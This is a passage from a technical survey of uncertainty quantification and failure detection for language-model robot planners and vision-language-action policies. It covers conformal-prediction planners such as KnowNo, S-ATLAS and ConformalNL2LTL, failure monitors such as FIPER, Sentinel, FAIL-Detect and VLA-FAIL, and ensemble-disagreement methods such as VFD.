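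In the first physical test, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to the tastes of an invented person, who liked, for example, eggs and fruit, and disliked donuts and sweets. The prompt listed only 10 of the 28 items, so the model had to guess the rest or ask. With a target of 75%, KnowNo made a correct plan in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%. It asked for help at 58% of steps. Simple Set, tuned to make equally good plans, asked at 72% of steps and completed 72% of tasks, one trial fewer. Without any help, the robot completed 38% of tasks.

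KnowNo's 37 successes in 50 trials are consistent with the guarantee but are weak evidence for it, since they are compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 84%. KnowNo asked at least one question in 46 of the 50 trials (92%), and about a quarter of the tasks still failed. A household would want a higher target success rate, which would mean more questions.

The second physical test put a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a counter, drawers, a microwave and three waste bins. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of tasks, but the robot completed 76%. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of tasks. Simple Set asked in 81% and planned correctly just as often, and the robot completed 75%. Without help, the plan was correct in 62% of tasks and the robot completed 51%.

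The gap between 87% and 76% comes from execution, which the guarantee does not cover. Ren and colleagues found that the robot's low-level actions succeeded about 86% of the time, and 0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75.

### Four conditions behind the guarantee

**The calibration and test scenarios come from the same distribution.** The researchers wrote a program that combined objects, instructions and hidden intentions, and drew both sets of scenarios from it. Instructions in a real home don't come from such a program. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples in the home, with the person stating what they meant. At ten instructions a day, collecting 400 examples would take 40 days.

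*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) calibrated KnowNo to a target of 85% and tested it on 100 written tasks with new scenes and instructions. The remaining options included what the user wanted in 85% of tasks with GPT-4 as the planner and 80% with the older GPT-3.5. These results are encouraging, but 100 tasks are too few to tell 80% from 85% reliably, and the tasks were text descriptions rather than views from a robot's camera.

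Even without any shift, the guarantee is an average over people. In one example, someone says "Put the soda in the drawer" in a kitchen with a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer and acted without asking. This happened to be what the person wanted, but Ren and colleagues attribute this choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. In a home where sodas always go in the middle drawer, that bias would cause a mistake every time.

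KnowNo's language model receives a list of objects from an image detector, and the method relies on that list being correct. In the sorting test, the detector often confused dark-coloured toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers never put such items on the table together. A detection error can stop the robot from asking a question it should ask. For example, if the detector misses the metal bowl, the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" seems clear.

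**The robot can carry out the chosen step.** In KnowNo's 50 sorting trials, the pick-and-place action failed only once, after the researchers put clear tape on toys such as the donut and the waffle so that the suction gripper could hold them. In the kitchen, a learned policy called RT-1 did most of the simple tasks, but for some hard ones, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers used scripted motions and assumed that the robot knew where the objects were. If actions succeeded only 86% of the time, the robot would need a correct plan about 99% of the time to complete 85% of tasks, and asking more questions about the instruction could not raise success above 86%.

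All the trials assume that the person answers correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of tasks and the person answers one question in twenty wrongly, success drops by about three percentage points. The harm from a careless answer depends on which options the robot offers. On a set of safety-critical tasks, Liang and colleagues found that 64% of the option sets KnowNo kept included an unsafe option. A person who taps the first suggestion without reading it could have the robot put a metal tray in the microwave.

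### Asking too often and acting too soon

A robot can meet its success target and still ask poor questions. If a person wants a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, this counts as a success by the usual measures because the right drink is on the list. The help rate doesn't identify the problem either, since a robot should ask often if its instructions are often ambiguous.

Liang and colleagues measure two errors separately. The over-ask rate is the share of clear instructions that the robot answers with a question. The over-step rate is the share of wrong or overconfident choices among the cases in which the robot was certain enough to act alone. They also report how often the robot's options exactly match the valid ones.

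Their own planner uses stored explanations of 400 example tasks. For each task, a person supplies the valid options and the language model writes an explanation of why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three most similar tasks and puts them in the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task before it chooses. In the "direct" version, it names the options it considers valid. In the calibrated version, a conformal threshold selects options based on the probabilities of the option letters, as in KnowNo.

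The table gives results for 200 kitchen tasks with added safety problems, such as trays that would melt in an oven. All three planners used GPT-4 Turbo, and the two calibrated ones had a target of 85%. Success means that the remaining options included what the user wanted.

| | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
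| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Over-step rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Options exactly right | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo met its target success rate almost exactly, yet it asked an unnecessary question on half of the clear instructions, and about a third of the choices it made without asking were wrong. Both can happen because the guarantee covers the success rate across all tasks combined. A robot that asks in 80 of 100 tasks and gets those right could fail 15 of the 20 it does alone and still succeed 85% of the time.

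Better reasoning before the threshold reduced both errors. It made the model's probabilities more informative, so the same target needed fewer spare options.

The direct planner, which has no guarantee, did best on almost every measure. Part of the difference in success is by design, because a planner calibrated for 85% should succeed about 85% of the time, and a higher target would make it succeed more often but also ask more questions. But the gap in exact answers is large, and Liang and colleagues name it as the main weakness of the calibrated version. Calibration lets the user choose the error rate in advance. The direct planner has no such setting, and its performance can drop when conditions change. On a related set of kitchen tasks it succeeded in 99.5% of cases, but in only 92% when the scenes and instructions were new.

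### Teams of robots

With several robots, there are too many possible joint actions to list in a multiple-choice question. If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 784 combinations and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. Letting the language model suggest four combinations doesn't solve this, because often none of them is valid. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) found that GPT-3.5's four suggestions included a valid one in 95% of planning steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten.

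In their planner, S-ATLAS, the robots take turns, and each picks from its own 28 actions after reading what the others have already chosen. The engineer now calibrates a sequence that covers every robot at every time step, and its score is still the lowest probability given to a correct choice. Each robot has its own set of remaining actions, so a person can see which robot needs help.

In a simulator of household tasks, the robot team made a correct plan in 94.6% of 110 missions at a target of 90%, and in 96.6% at a target of 95%. With only 30 calibration sequences, rounding alone would raise the second figure to 30/31, or 96.8%. The robots asked a person about 4.4% and 8.1% of their decisions, respectively. These rates are lower than KnowNo's, but each mission contains many decisions. If questions came independently, a mission with 30 decisions would have about a 74% chance of at least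 one question at the 4.4% rate.

With a conformal threshold, a robot asks for help more often when its language model is weaker. At the 90% target, the robots asked for help with 25% of decisions using Llama 2, 8.9% using its successor Llama 3 (both small open models) and 4.4% using GPT-3.5. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E for no good reason, and KnowNo compensated by asking for help in 86% of tasks, while still planning correctly in 87%. Language models have improved greatly since these trials, so planners today would probably need less help than these rates suggest when the difficulty lies in reasoning. When the difficulty is a preference the person hasn't stated, a better model has no more information than a weaker one.

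Wang and colleagues also let a robot try other speaking orders before it asks a person for help. In two of five cases with more than one option left, a new order reduced the set to one. They argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration sequences can also use random orders. But a robot that reshuffles until one option remains is selecting an order that makes it look certain, and the remaining option can still be wrong. Their main tests did not use this feature, so they do not show whether the guarantee holds with it. The guarantee also assumes flawless execution and truthful answers, as KnowNo's does.

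### Translating instructions into logic

Some planners can prove that a plan satisfies a task if someone writes the task in a formal language. Linear temporal logic is one such language, with operators for ideas such as "always" and "eventually". "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes roughly "the robot eventually holds the red box, and after that eventually puts the box down in storage". Writing these formulas takes expertise, and a language model that translates instructions into them can make mistakes.

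*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the model build the formula one piece at a time. Many commercial models do not expose their probabilities, so the system asks the same question several times and counts the answers. In the paper's example, the five answers are "red box" twice, "red package" once, "green bottle" once and one that breaks the rules. The system drops the invalid answer and merges "red package" into "red box" because their meanings are close, which leaves 75% for the box and 25% for the bottle. A conformal threshold then determines which answers are kept.

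If more than one piece remains, the system consults a second language model before asking the user. It keeps only the pieces that appear in both models' sets and asks the user to choose if there are still several. The calibration score is the lowest frequency that either model gave to the correct piece at any step, so whenever the score reaches the threshold, both sets contain the correct piece. However, the worse of the two models determines the threshold. If either model fails to produce the correct piece in too many calibration examples, the threshold drops to zero and rules nothing out.

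Consulting the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%. In one result, the system translated 99% of new instructions correctly with a user intervention rate of 0.378%. Sundarsingh and colleagues also report strong results on instructions unlike the calibration examples, which the proof does not cover.

A second model helps when the first has misinterpreted something, but two models with the same bias, such as a preference for top drawers, will give the same wrong answer. The guarantee also covers only the formula, not its execution, so a robot can still drop the red box on the way to storage.

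### Planners that look at the scene themselves

A vision-language model reads the camera image directly, so it doesn't need a separate list of objects. But the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters are a doubtful basis for a threshold. Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, point out that these models can give a high probability to an answer that describes something not in the image.

FUSE computes one uncertainty score from the model's input and its answers. The model turns the image and the text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and FUSE learns to replace each embedding with a probability distribution that is wider when the image or the text is ambiguous. This gives a first estimate of the uncertainty before the model answers. The model then answers the same question several times, and FUSE measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

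Bayes' rule combines the uncertainty estimated from the input with the uncertainty estimated from the answers, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. If the input gives an estimate of 0.3 with a variance of 0.04, and the answers give 0.7 with a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate is (0.3/0.04 + 0.7/0.01) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.01) = 0.62. The score is meant to be calibrated, so that answers with a score of 0.2 are right about 80% of the time. Zhang and Carlone report better calibration than earlier methods on several benchmarks of questions about images.

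The paper on the FUSE score calls the ambiguity of the input aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the model's answers epistemic uncertainty. This use of "epistemic" is looser than the definition based on several versions of a model, because all the answers come from one model. If two bowls are on the counter and the instruction doesn't say which one to use, the answers will differ even if the model knows everything about bowls. A planner could use the FUSE score to decide whether to trust a step, and an engineer could set a conformal threshold on it. But unlike a single score, KnowNo's list of remaining options gives the person something to choose from, even though it includes unnecessary entries.

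## Lab trials of monitors trained only on successful runs

A planner that can ask which bowl a person means still needs a failure detector to tell when the gripper has closed without grasping anything. Training the detector on recorded failures is difficult because they are hard to collect, and they may not include the ones that appear only after deployment, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* points out. Failures are also varied. Xu and colleagues show one policy failing in six ways at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg: it dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted in three different positions, or never picked it up.

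Successful runs are easier to get than failed ones because engineers already have demonstrations and test rollouts that succeeded. A monitor can learn from these what images and planned movements normally look like, then score how far the current ones deviate. This works only if failures differ from successes in the robot's images or planned movements.

### Scatter among sampled movements

Action-chunk entropy, a score that Römer and colleagues introduced in their 2025 system FIPER, measures how scattered the policy's plans are. The policy generates a batch of chunks from the same observation, between 30 and 256 of them depending on the task. For each future moment i in the chunk, the software divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts the share p_c of predicted gripper positions that fall in each cell c. The entropy at that moment and the score for the whole chunk of H actions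 are

E_i = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

s = E_0 + E_1 + … + E_(H−1)

Suppose the policy generates 32 chunks. If all the positions at one moment fall in the same cell, the entropy is 0 bits. If half fall in one cell, on the way to a bowl on the left, and half in another, on the way to a bowl on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. Moving the bowls farther apart would increase the variance but not the entropy. If every position has its own cell, the entropy is 5 bits.

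Entropy is still misleading in tasks with several valid solutions, because it reflects how many alternatives there are but not how good they are. A robot that is equally likely to start with any of four identical cups has an entropy of 2 bits, while one whose samples split evenly between a cup and an empty patch of table has only 1 bit but will fail half the time. Summing entropy over timesteps exaggerates the effect. If two equally good routes separate at the first action of an eight-action chunk, the total is 8 bits, although the robot faces a single 1-bit choice.

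Calibration corrects some of this, because a threshold that varies over time will be high at any stage where the successful rollouts also had four cups to choose from. But at those stages, confusion raises an alarm only if it scatters the samples more than they normally scatter in successful rollouts. If every sample leads to the same wrong place, the entropy is zero and the monitor raises no alarm.

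### Agreement between one plan and the next

A policy that plans 16 actions and executes 8 before planning again covers the next 8 moments twice, once in the old chunk and once in the new one. If the two plans keep disagreeing, the robot is probably behaving erratically. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel around this idea. Two individual chunks can differ just because the policy sampled two valid routes, so Sentinel's consistency score, STAC, compares whole batches. At each planning step it computes a statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one over the moments they share, and it keeps a running total:

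η_t = D(batch 0, batch 1) + D(batch 1, batch 2) + … up to time t

The monitor adds up the distances and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold taken from the totals of successful rollouts. Adding up the distances can catch a slight jitter that never stops.

STAC cannot detect failures in which a robot steadily and smoothly does the wrong thing. To catch these, Sentinel also shows video of the rollout to a vision-language model, GPT-4o, and asks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Sentinel relies on STAC for urgent, erratic failures. Together the two parts detected over 97% of failures in simulated and physical tests, 18% more than either part alone.

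Later trials exposed two weaknesses in STAC. One appears when the robot settles on one of several valid routes. Before the arm moves, half the samples may lead to the left bowl and half to the right, and a moment later all of them lead left. The distance between the two batches is large even though nothing has gone wrong. Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's poor results on tasks with several valid orders or routes to this. In their sorting task, where a robot pushes two blocks into boxes of the matching colour, STAC detected 9% of failures.

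The other weakness is that a running total keeps growing, so a rollout can cross the threshold just by lasting a long time. In Xu and colleagues' nut task, successful rollouts took 151 time steps on average, and STAC's average alarm came at step 352. When they replaced its constant threshold with one that changes over time, the average alarm moved to step 119. When most rollouts succeed, weighted accuracy depends mainly on the share of failures caught. With the new threshold, it doubled from 0.38 to 0.76 in the nut task but fell from 0.31 to 0.22 in a task with a drinks can.

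In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) use a version that takes less computation because it needs only the chunks the robot generates anyway. Their action chunk consistency score is the average difference between the old and new gripper positions in a given direction over the moments both plans cover, divided by how far the new plan moves the gripper in that direction. If the old plan has the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm and the new one at 11, 13 and 15 cm, the average difference is 1 cm, the planned movement is 4 cm and the score is 0.25. During a careful insertion that moves the gripper only 1 cm, the same 1 cm difference gives a score of 1. Because a single change of plan is normal, the monitor smooths the score by adding 90% of its previous smoothed value to 10% of the new score.

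### Novelty of what the robot sees

Three other scores measure novelty. They usually use the embedding that the policy's own image encoder computes from the camera view, because the encoder has learned to drop details that don't matter for the task.

Random network distillation uses two neural networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce the output of g on observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between their outputs:

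s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

The distance is small on familiar observations because f was trained on similar ones. On unfamiliar observations f has had no such training, so the outputs usually differ.

A density model estimates how probable an observation is among the successful ones. Xu and colleagues' version, logpZO, trains a flow-matching network to turn successful observations into standard random noise. A new observation O goes through the network in one step,

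Z = O + f(O, 0)

and the score is the squared length of Z. Familiar observations become ordinary noise, while unfamiliar ones tend to become vectors that are too long. Computing the probability of O directly would require an integral that is hard to estimate when O has thousands of numbers.

The Mahalanobis distance needs no additional network. Seligmann and colleagues take the features h that the policy computes just before its last layer, along with their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the training data, and compute

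m = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If both are 0.5 from their means, the first adds 0.25 to the score and the second adds 25.

In a flow-matching policy these features also depend on the random noise that starts each chunk, so the same image would get a different score each time. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the features from one fixed noise sample. They also keep a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk and use the highest score. Random network distillation and the density score, computed from the same features, did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on average over six physical tasks. The Mahalanobis distance took 70 minutes to prepare, and the other two took 153 and 183.

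### FAIL-Detect: nine signals on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, has two stages. The first reduces each moment to one score using only data from successful runs, and the second compares the score with a conformal threshold that varies over time. Because the stages are separate, the researchers could test nine scores in nearly the same way. These included STAC, logpZO, random network distillation, a direct density estimate, the distance to the nearest cluster of training images, the smoothness of the planned movement, and two networks that learn to output their own uncertainty.

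The simulated tasks were putting a nut on a peg, moving a can between bins, assembling a tool hanger, and passing a hammer between two arms. Each had a normal version and one in which the camera jumped up 10 cm partway through. In the physical tasks, two robot arms either folded a red towel or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The researchers changed these scenes by pulling the towel away mid-fold, crumpling it at the start and adding a blue spatula, or providing a green cloth when the training data had only white and grey ones.

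Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing gives 50%. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robots. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would need to catch only 57% of failures to reach 76%. These figures are optimistic because they use the best-performing score for each test, picked after the results were in, while an engineer would have to choose a score beforehand.

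The density score logpZO would be a sensible choice. In simulation, it ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons, compared with 10 for random network distillation and 9 for STAC. It was among the three fastest in seven of eight timing comparisons, and its alarms usually came before a successful rollout would have ended. It took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, while STAC took 1.45 and was too slow to run on the physical robots.

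Many of the early alarms still came after the damage. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the score jumps when the nut slips from the gripper or when both arms drop the hammer. An alarm at that moment can stop the robot from carrying an empty gripper to the peg, but it comes too late to prevent the hammer from falling.

The physical trials are weak evidence about thresholds. They used 20 to 50 test rollouts per setting, and five of the eight conformal bands had too few successful rollouts to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. That guarantee requires at least 19 rollouts for setting the band's width, and these five had 12 to 18. With 12, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/13, or 7.7%. In simulation, the threshold from the normal scenes still worked after the camera moved, but on the physical robots it had to be recalibrated when the scene changed.

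### FIPER: both alarms must agree

FIPER combines random network distillation with action-chunk entropy. Römer and colleagues argue that a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and that its plans can scatter briefly in a successful run, but that the two together are a sign of failure. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps to limit the effect of one odd image, and the robot stops only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

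Suppose a robot is reaching for a bowl on a worktop it has never seen, and the window covers two planning steps.

1. The camera image goes through the two networks, which for simplicity output two numbers each. The fixed network gives (0.2, 0.9) and the trained one gives (0.5, 0.5), so the novelty score is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The previous step scored 0.4, so the sum is 0.9. The threshold is 0.7, and the novelty part issues a warning.
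2. From the same image, the policy generates eight chunks of two actions. At both moments, four of the gripper positions lead to the left side of the rim and four to the right, which gives 1 bit each and a score of 2. The previous step also scored 2, so the sum is 4. The threshold is 5, and the entropy part issues no warning.
3. FIPER needs both warnings, so the robot carries on. A rule that accepted either warning would have stopped it.

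If the eight chunks had instead fallen into four cells, two in each, at the first moment and into eight different cells at the second, the score would be 2 + 3 = 5 and the sum would be 7. Both parts would then issue a warning and the robot would stop. But if all eight chunks had led to the same spot a centimetre beside the rim, the entropy would be zero, and FIPER would not stop the robot before it missed the bowl, even though the novelty score had flagged the scene.

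Römer and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them, and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). To cause failures, they changed the size of the blocks, twisted the rope or moved the chair. The table shows averages over the five tasks, and its detection times include only the failures that were caught.

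| Monitor | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 89% | 55% | 0.18 |
| Entropy alone | 92% | 44% | 0.25 |
| Both required (FIPER) | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Density score (logpZO) | 55% | 16% | 0.35 |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 0.42 |

Compared with entropy alone, requiring both warnings reduced false alarms without missing more failures, though the alarms came slightly later. Most of the reduction came from the chair task, where the false-alarm rate fell from 40% to 7% in a test of 20 rollouts, about 13 of them successful. In the three simulated tasks, FIPER's false-alarm rate was only one to three percentage points lower than that of entropy alone.

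A robot that interrupts a third of its successful runs is not close to useful in a home. The conformal guarantee was meant to hold the false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%, but it does not apply to the headline result, because FIPER did best with a threshold calculated separately for each moment, which gives a rollout many chances to cross it. With a proper conformal band, FIPER caught 72% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 16%, and its detection time rose to 0.47. With the same band, stopping on either warning caught 98% of failures but interrupted 82% of successful runs.

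Even 16% is above the target. One reason is that the test included changed scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. Another is that the researchers trained the novelty network on the same rollouts they used for calibration, so its scores on those rollouts were probably lower than on new successful ones. The physical tasks also had only ten calibration rollouts, too few to guarantee a rate below about 9%. Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type that worked best for each monitor on the test tasks, so all the results in the table are somewhat optimistic.

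### VLA-FAIL: either alarm is enough

Seligmann and colleagues take the opposite approach and raise an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance or the action consistency score crosses its threshold. They found that the two scores detect different failures. Consistency works well when the robot starts to move jerkily in an unfamiliar situation. The Mahalanobis distance works better when the robot keeps repeating the same failed attempt or makes a default movement unrelated to the scene, and it usually detects failures earlier.

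If a monitor raises an alarm when either of two detectors fires, an engineer could keep its false-alarm rate within 5% by calibrating each detector at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successful rollouts instead of 19.

The experiments tested two vision-language-action models, the large π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, in simulation and on six physical tasks with about 80 rollouts per policy and task. One of the main measures, none of which depends on a threshold, is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if every failure scores higher than every success and about equal to the share of failures if the score is useless. Averaged over the physical tasks, the combined monitor reached 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.77 with π0.5. Consistency alone did equally well with X-VLA and better with π0.5, at 0.83. In a kitchen task with π0.5, consistency alone reached 0.99, but the Mahalanobis distance reached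 only 0.62 and lowered the combined score to 0.74. The main reasons to combine them are therefore earlier alarms and better detection on tasks where consistency does poorly, such as one with a drawer. On a measure that also rewards early alarms, the combination was better than consistency alone with X-VLA and about equal with π0.5.

The combined monitor added only 3 milliseconds to the 136 that X-VLA needs to generate a chunk, and 1 millisecond to the 77 that π0.5 needs. It requires the policy's fine-tuning data, which a company that buys a finished policy may not have. It also misses failures in which both the features and the movements look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops halfway or ignores the instruction.

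In the same trials, the usefulness of a signal depended heavily on the policy and the setting. In simulation, STAC had a nearly perfect area of 1.00 with X-VLA but only 0.45 with π0.5. On the physical robots, it averaged 0.48 with X-VLA and 0.78 with π0.5. The share of failures differs between these tests, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the simulation result was a poor guide to how well STAC would work with X-VLA on a real arm.

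### From an alarm to a probability, and to another building

None of these monitors can tell a person how likely the robot is to succeed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure given a score s is

P(fail | s) = p(s | fail) · π / [p(s | fail) · π + p(s | success) · (1 − π)]

where π is the share of attempts that fail. Successful rollouts supply only p(s | success). Suppose a certain high score turns up in 2% of successes, and 10% of attempts fail. If the score also turns up in 40% of failures, a robot with that score has a 69% chance of failing. If it turns up in 2% of failures, because most of them are smooth and confident mistakes, the chance is 10%, the same as before anyone looked at the score. The successful rollouts are identical in both cases.

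Successful runs can establish a false-alarm rate only for the laboratory where the robot recorded them. Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues also tested changed scenes, but only with changes they staged themselves, such as longer blocks or a crumpled towel. In a new home, where everything in view changes at once, a novelty score could stay above its laboratory threshold all day. An either-or rule would then stop the robot constantly, and FIPER's rule would depend on entropy alone, which had a false-alarm rate of 44% in Römer and colleagues' tests. Action consistency might work better in new homes because it makes no direct comparison with the training images. But its threshold still comes from how much the robot's plans wavered in the laboratory, and an unfamiliar kitchen could make them waver more even when the robot succeeds.

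## Comparing uncertainty from several models with uncertainty from one

Action-chunk entropy is zero when every sampled chunk leads to the same spot beside the rim of a bowl, whether the policy learned to reach there from the demonstrations or is guessing. An engineer can find out which by training a second policy on the same demonstrations and checking whether it reaches for the same spot. Researchers call a group of policies trained this way a deep ensemble. Training and running a second large model takes a lot of compute, so several recent methods try to get the same information from one model.

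### Why separately trained policies disagree

Where demonstrations are plentiful, any network trained to match them must produce much the same actions. Where they are sparse, many different networks fit equally well, and which one training produces depends on chance factors such as the order of the examples. Disagreement between policies therefore indicates situations where the demonstrations don't determine the action. EnsembleDAgger, a 2019 method, used such disagreement to decide when an expert should take over from a robot.

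Repeated samples from one policy differ only in their starting noise, so they measure how varied that policy's actions are. This variation can still resemble disagreement between policies. Keller and colleagues studied a policy that had demonstrations for only three of ten tasks. Its samples happened to vary more on the seven unfamiliar tasks, so their entropy ranked the tasks by number of demonstrations fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match). After ten rounds of extra training, every task had some demonstrations, and the correlation fell to 0.21. The correlation for a measure of disagreement between two policies was still 0.82.

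Training an ensemble of large policies from scratch would take too much compute, so in their 2026 paper Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy twice, shuffling the same demonstrations differently each time. However, both copies could inherit the same mistake from the pretrained model and agree on it. Larger ensembles tracked task success about as well as pairs did, so the researchers mostly use two copies.

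### Velocity-field disagreement

Comparing the finished action chunks of two policies can suggest disagreement when the policies agree completely. If both have learned that either of two bowls will do, a sample from one may go to the left bowl while a sample from the other goes to the right. Römer and colleagues' score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), avoids this problem by running both networks on the same half-finished chunk.

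1. Fill a chunk with random numbers.
2. Run both networks on this chunk and the current observation, which gives two corrections, v₁ and v₂.
3. Add the squared difference ‖v₁ − v₂‖² to a running total, weighted by s/(1−s), where s rises from 0 in the first round to 0.9 in the tenth.
4. Apply only the first policy's correction to the chunk and return to step 2.

The software divides the total by the number of rounds, repeats the procedure with the second policy's corrections steering the chunk, and averages the results over several draws of noise:

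VFD = average over noise and both policies of (1/10) Σ_s [s/(1−s)] · ‖v₁(x_s, o) − v₂(x_s, o)‖²

The score is zero when both policies have learned that either bowl is acceptable, because their corrections are the same at every round. The score is high when one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, because their corrections move the same chunk in different directions.

The weight comes from a theorem that the weighted differences, integrated along the path, equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average divergence between members of an ensemble is an approximate upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. Late rounds count for more because little noise remains in the chunk by then, so a small difference in the corrections is enough to separate the two policies' actions. If the corrections differ by 0.2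 in a single number at every round, the squared difference is 0.04. The ten weights add up to 19.3, so the score is 0.04 × 19.3 / 10 ≈ 0.077. The last round accounts for almost half of it.

Römer and colleagues tested VFD on LIBERO-Long (called LIBERO-10 in other papers), a set of ten long household tasks in the LIBERO simulator. They averaged VFD over each task's starting images and compared the result with the policy's success rate on that task, using a measure on which 1 would mean that success always falls as uncertainty rises. VFD reached 0.71 with SmolVLA, 0.53 with X-VLA and 0.44 with FastWAM, a 6-billion-parameter policy built on a video model. The strongest alternative, GU, generates one chunk from each policy using the same noise and sums the log-variances between the chunks. It reached 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27 on the same three policies.

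Römer and colleagues call this property calibration, but the rank correlation compares only the order of ten tasks. A VFD score of 0.077 does not correspond to any particular chance of failure.

### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

SAVE, a procedure from the same paper, uses VFD to decide which demonstrations a person should record next. In each round it scores the starting image of every candidate situation, averages the scores for each task, and draws tasks at random with a probability proportional to

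(average uncertainty of the task)^τ

With τ = 2.5, a task with twice the uncertainty of another is about 5.7 times as likely to be chosen. Drawing tasks at random keeps SAVE from spending the whole budget on one difficult task. SAVE then requests a demonstration from the most uncertain starting position in the chosen task. Fine-tuning mixes the new demonstrations with old ones so that the policy keeps the skills it already had.

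In simulation with SmolVLA, SAVE with VFD needed 22% fewer demonstrations than SAVE with GU and 50% fewer than random selection to reach the same success rate. Römer and colleagues tried several values of τ for each score and reported the one with the highest final success, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. Most of the gain came from choosing uncertain tasks, which raised success by 11.1 percentage points over the last three rounds compared with an even spread across tasks. Choosing uncertain starting positions within a task instead of random ones added 3.4 points.

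On a physical arm that placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer, the policy averaged 47% success after 150 requested demonstrations with VFD and 39% with random selection. GU did worse than random selection on the arm, although it had done clearly better in simulation. Each evaluation used 30 rollouts, with partial credit for finished stages, so the eight-point lead is modest evidence that VFD is better than random selection.

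### VFD as an alarm

The same score can detect failures when it is computed during a rollout. VFD had an average balanced accuracy of 72% across a simple pushing task, LIBERO scenes with staged changes and the physical arm, compared with 64% for the density score logpZO. Its main advantage was in unfamiliar scenes that the policy could handle. VFD raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO. In the pushing task, which had no unfamiliar scenes, VFD caught only 38% of failures.

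The thresholds did not carry over well to changed scenes. Römer and colleagues set them on successful runs in unchanged scenes, aiming for false alarms in roughly one run in ten. When they changed the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the background or the sensor noise in simulation, VFD raised false alarms in 34% to 46% of successful runs. It also caught at least 90% of failures in these tests, so its scores still helped distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

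The second model added 89 milliseconds to the 170 that SmolVLA needed for each chunk on the physical arm. Comparing the two networks at a single late round cut the extra time to 49 milliseconds and lowered balanced accuracy only from 73% to 72%. Römer and colleagues also replaced the second model with a copy of the policy with random noise added to its weights. This needed no extra training and reached 68% balanced accuracy, although they chose the amount of noise by trying many settings. Another detector disturbs the hidden activations of a single policy instead of its weights.

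### A variance from one policy's embeddings

Two policies tend to agree where demonstrations are dense, so their disagreement indirectly measures coverage. Keller and colleagues measure coverage directly, without changing the policy. They store the embeddings that a trained policy computes for its training demonstrations, then calculate how well these cover each new observation.

The calculation comes from Gaussian processes, a statistical model that treats an unknown function as random and narrows it down with each observed point. Nearby inputs have similar outputs under the model, so an observation reduces the uncertainty around it. The similarity of two embeddings z and z′ is

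k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With stored embeddings Z, the remaining variance at a new embedding z is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here K holds the similarities among the stored embeddings, and λ is a small constant that represents noise. The formula does not use actions or records of success or failure, so fitting it requires only a pass over the demonstrations and one matrix factorization, with no training.

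With λ = 0.01 and one stored embedding, the variance at that embedding is λ/(1+λ), or about 0.01. It rises to 1 − 0.368/1.01 ≈ 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and to almost exactly 1 at 3ℓ. Adding a second demonstration with an identical embedding barely changes the variance at distance ℓ, from 0.636 to 0.634. If the second embedding instead lies at distance ℓ on the opposite side of the query point, the variance drops to 0.36. The matrix inverse discounts demonstrations that repeat each other, which is useful when choosing which ones to collect.

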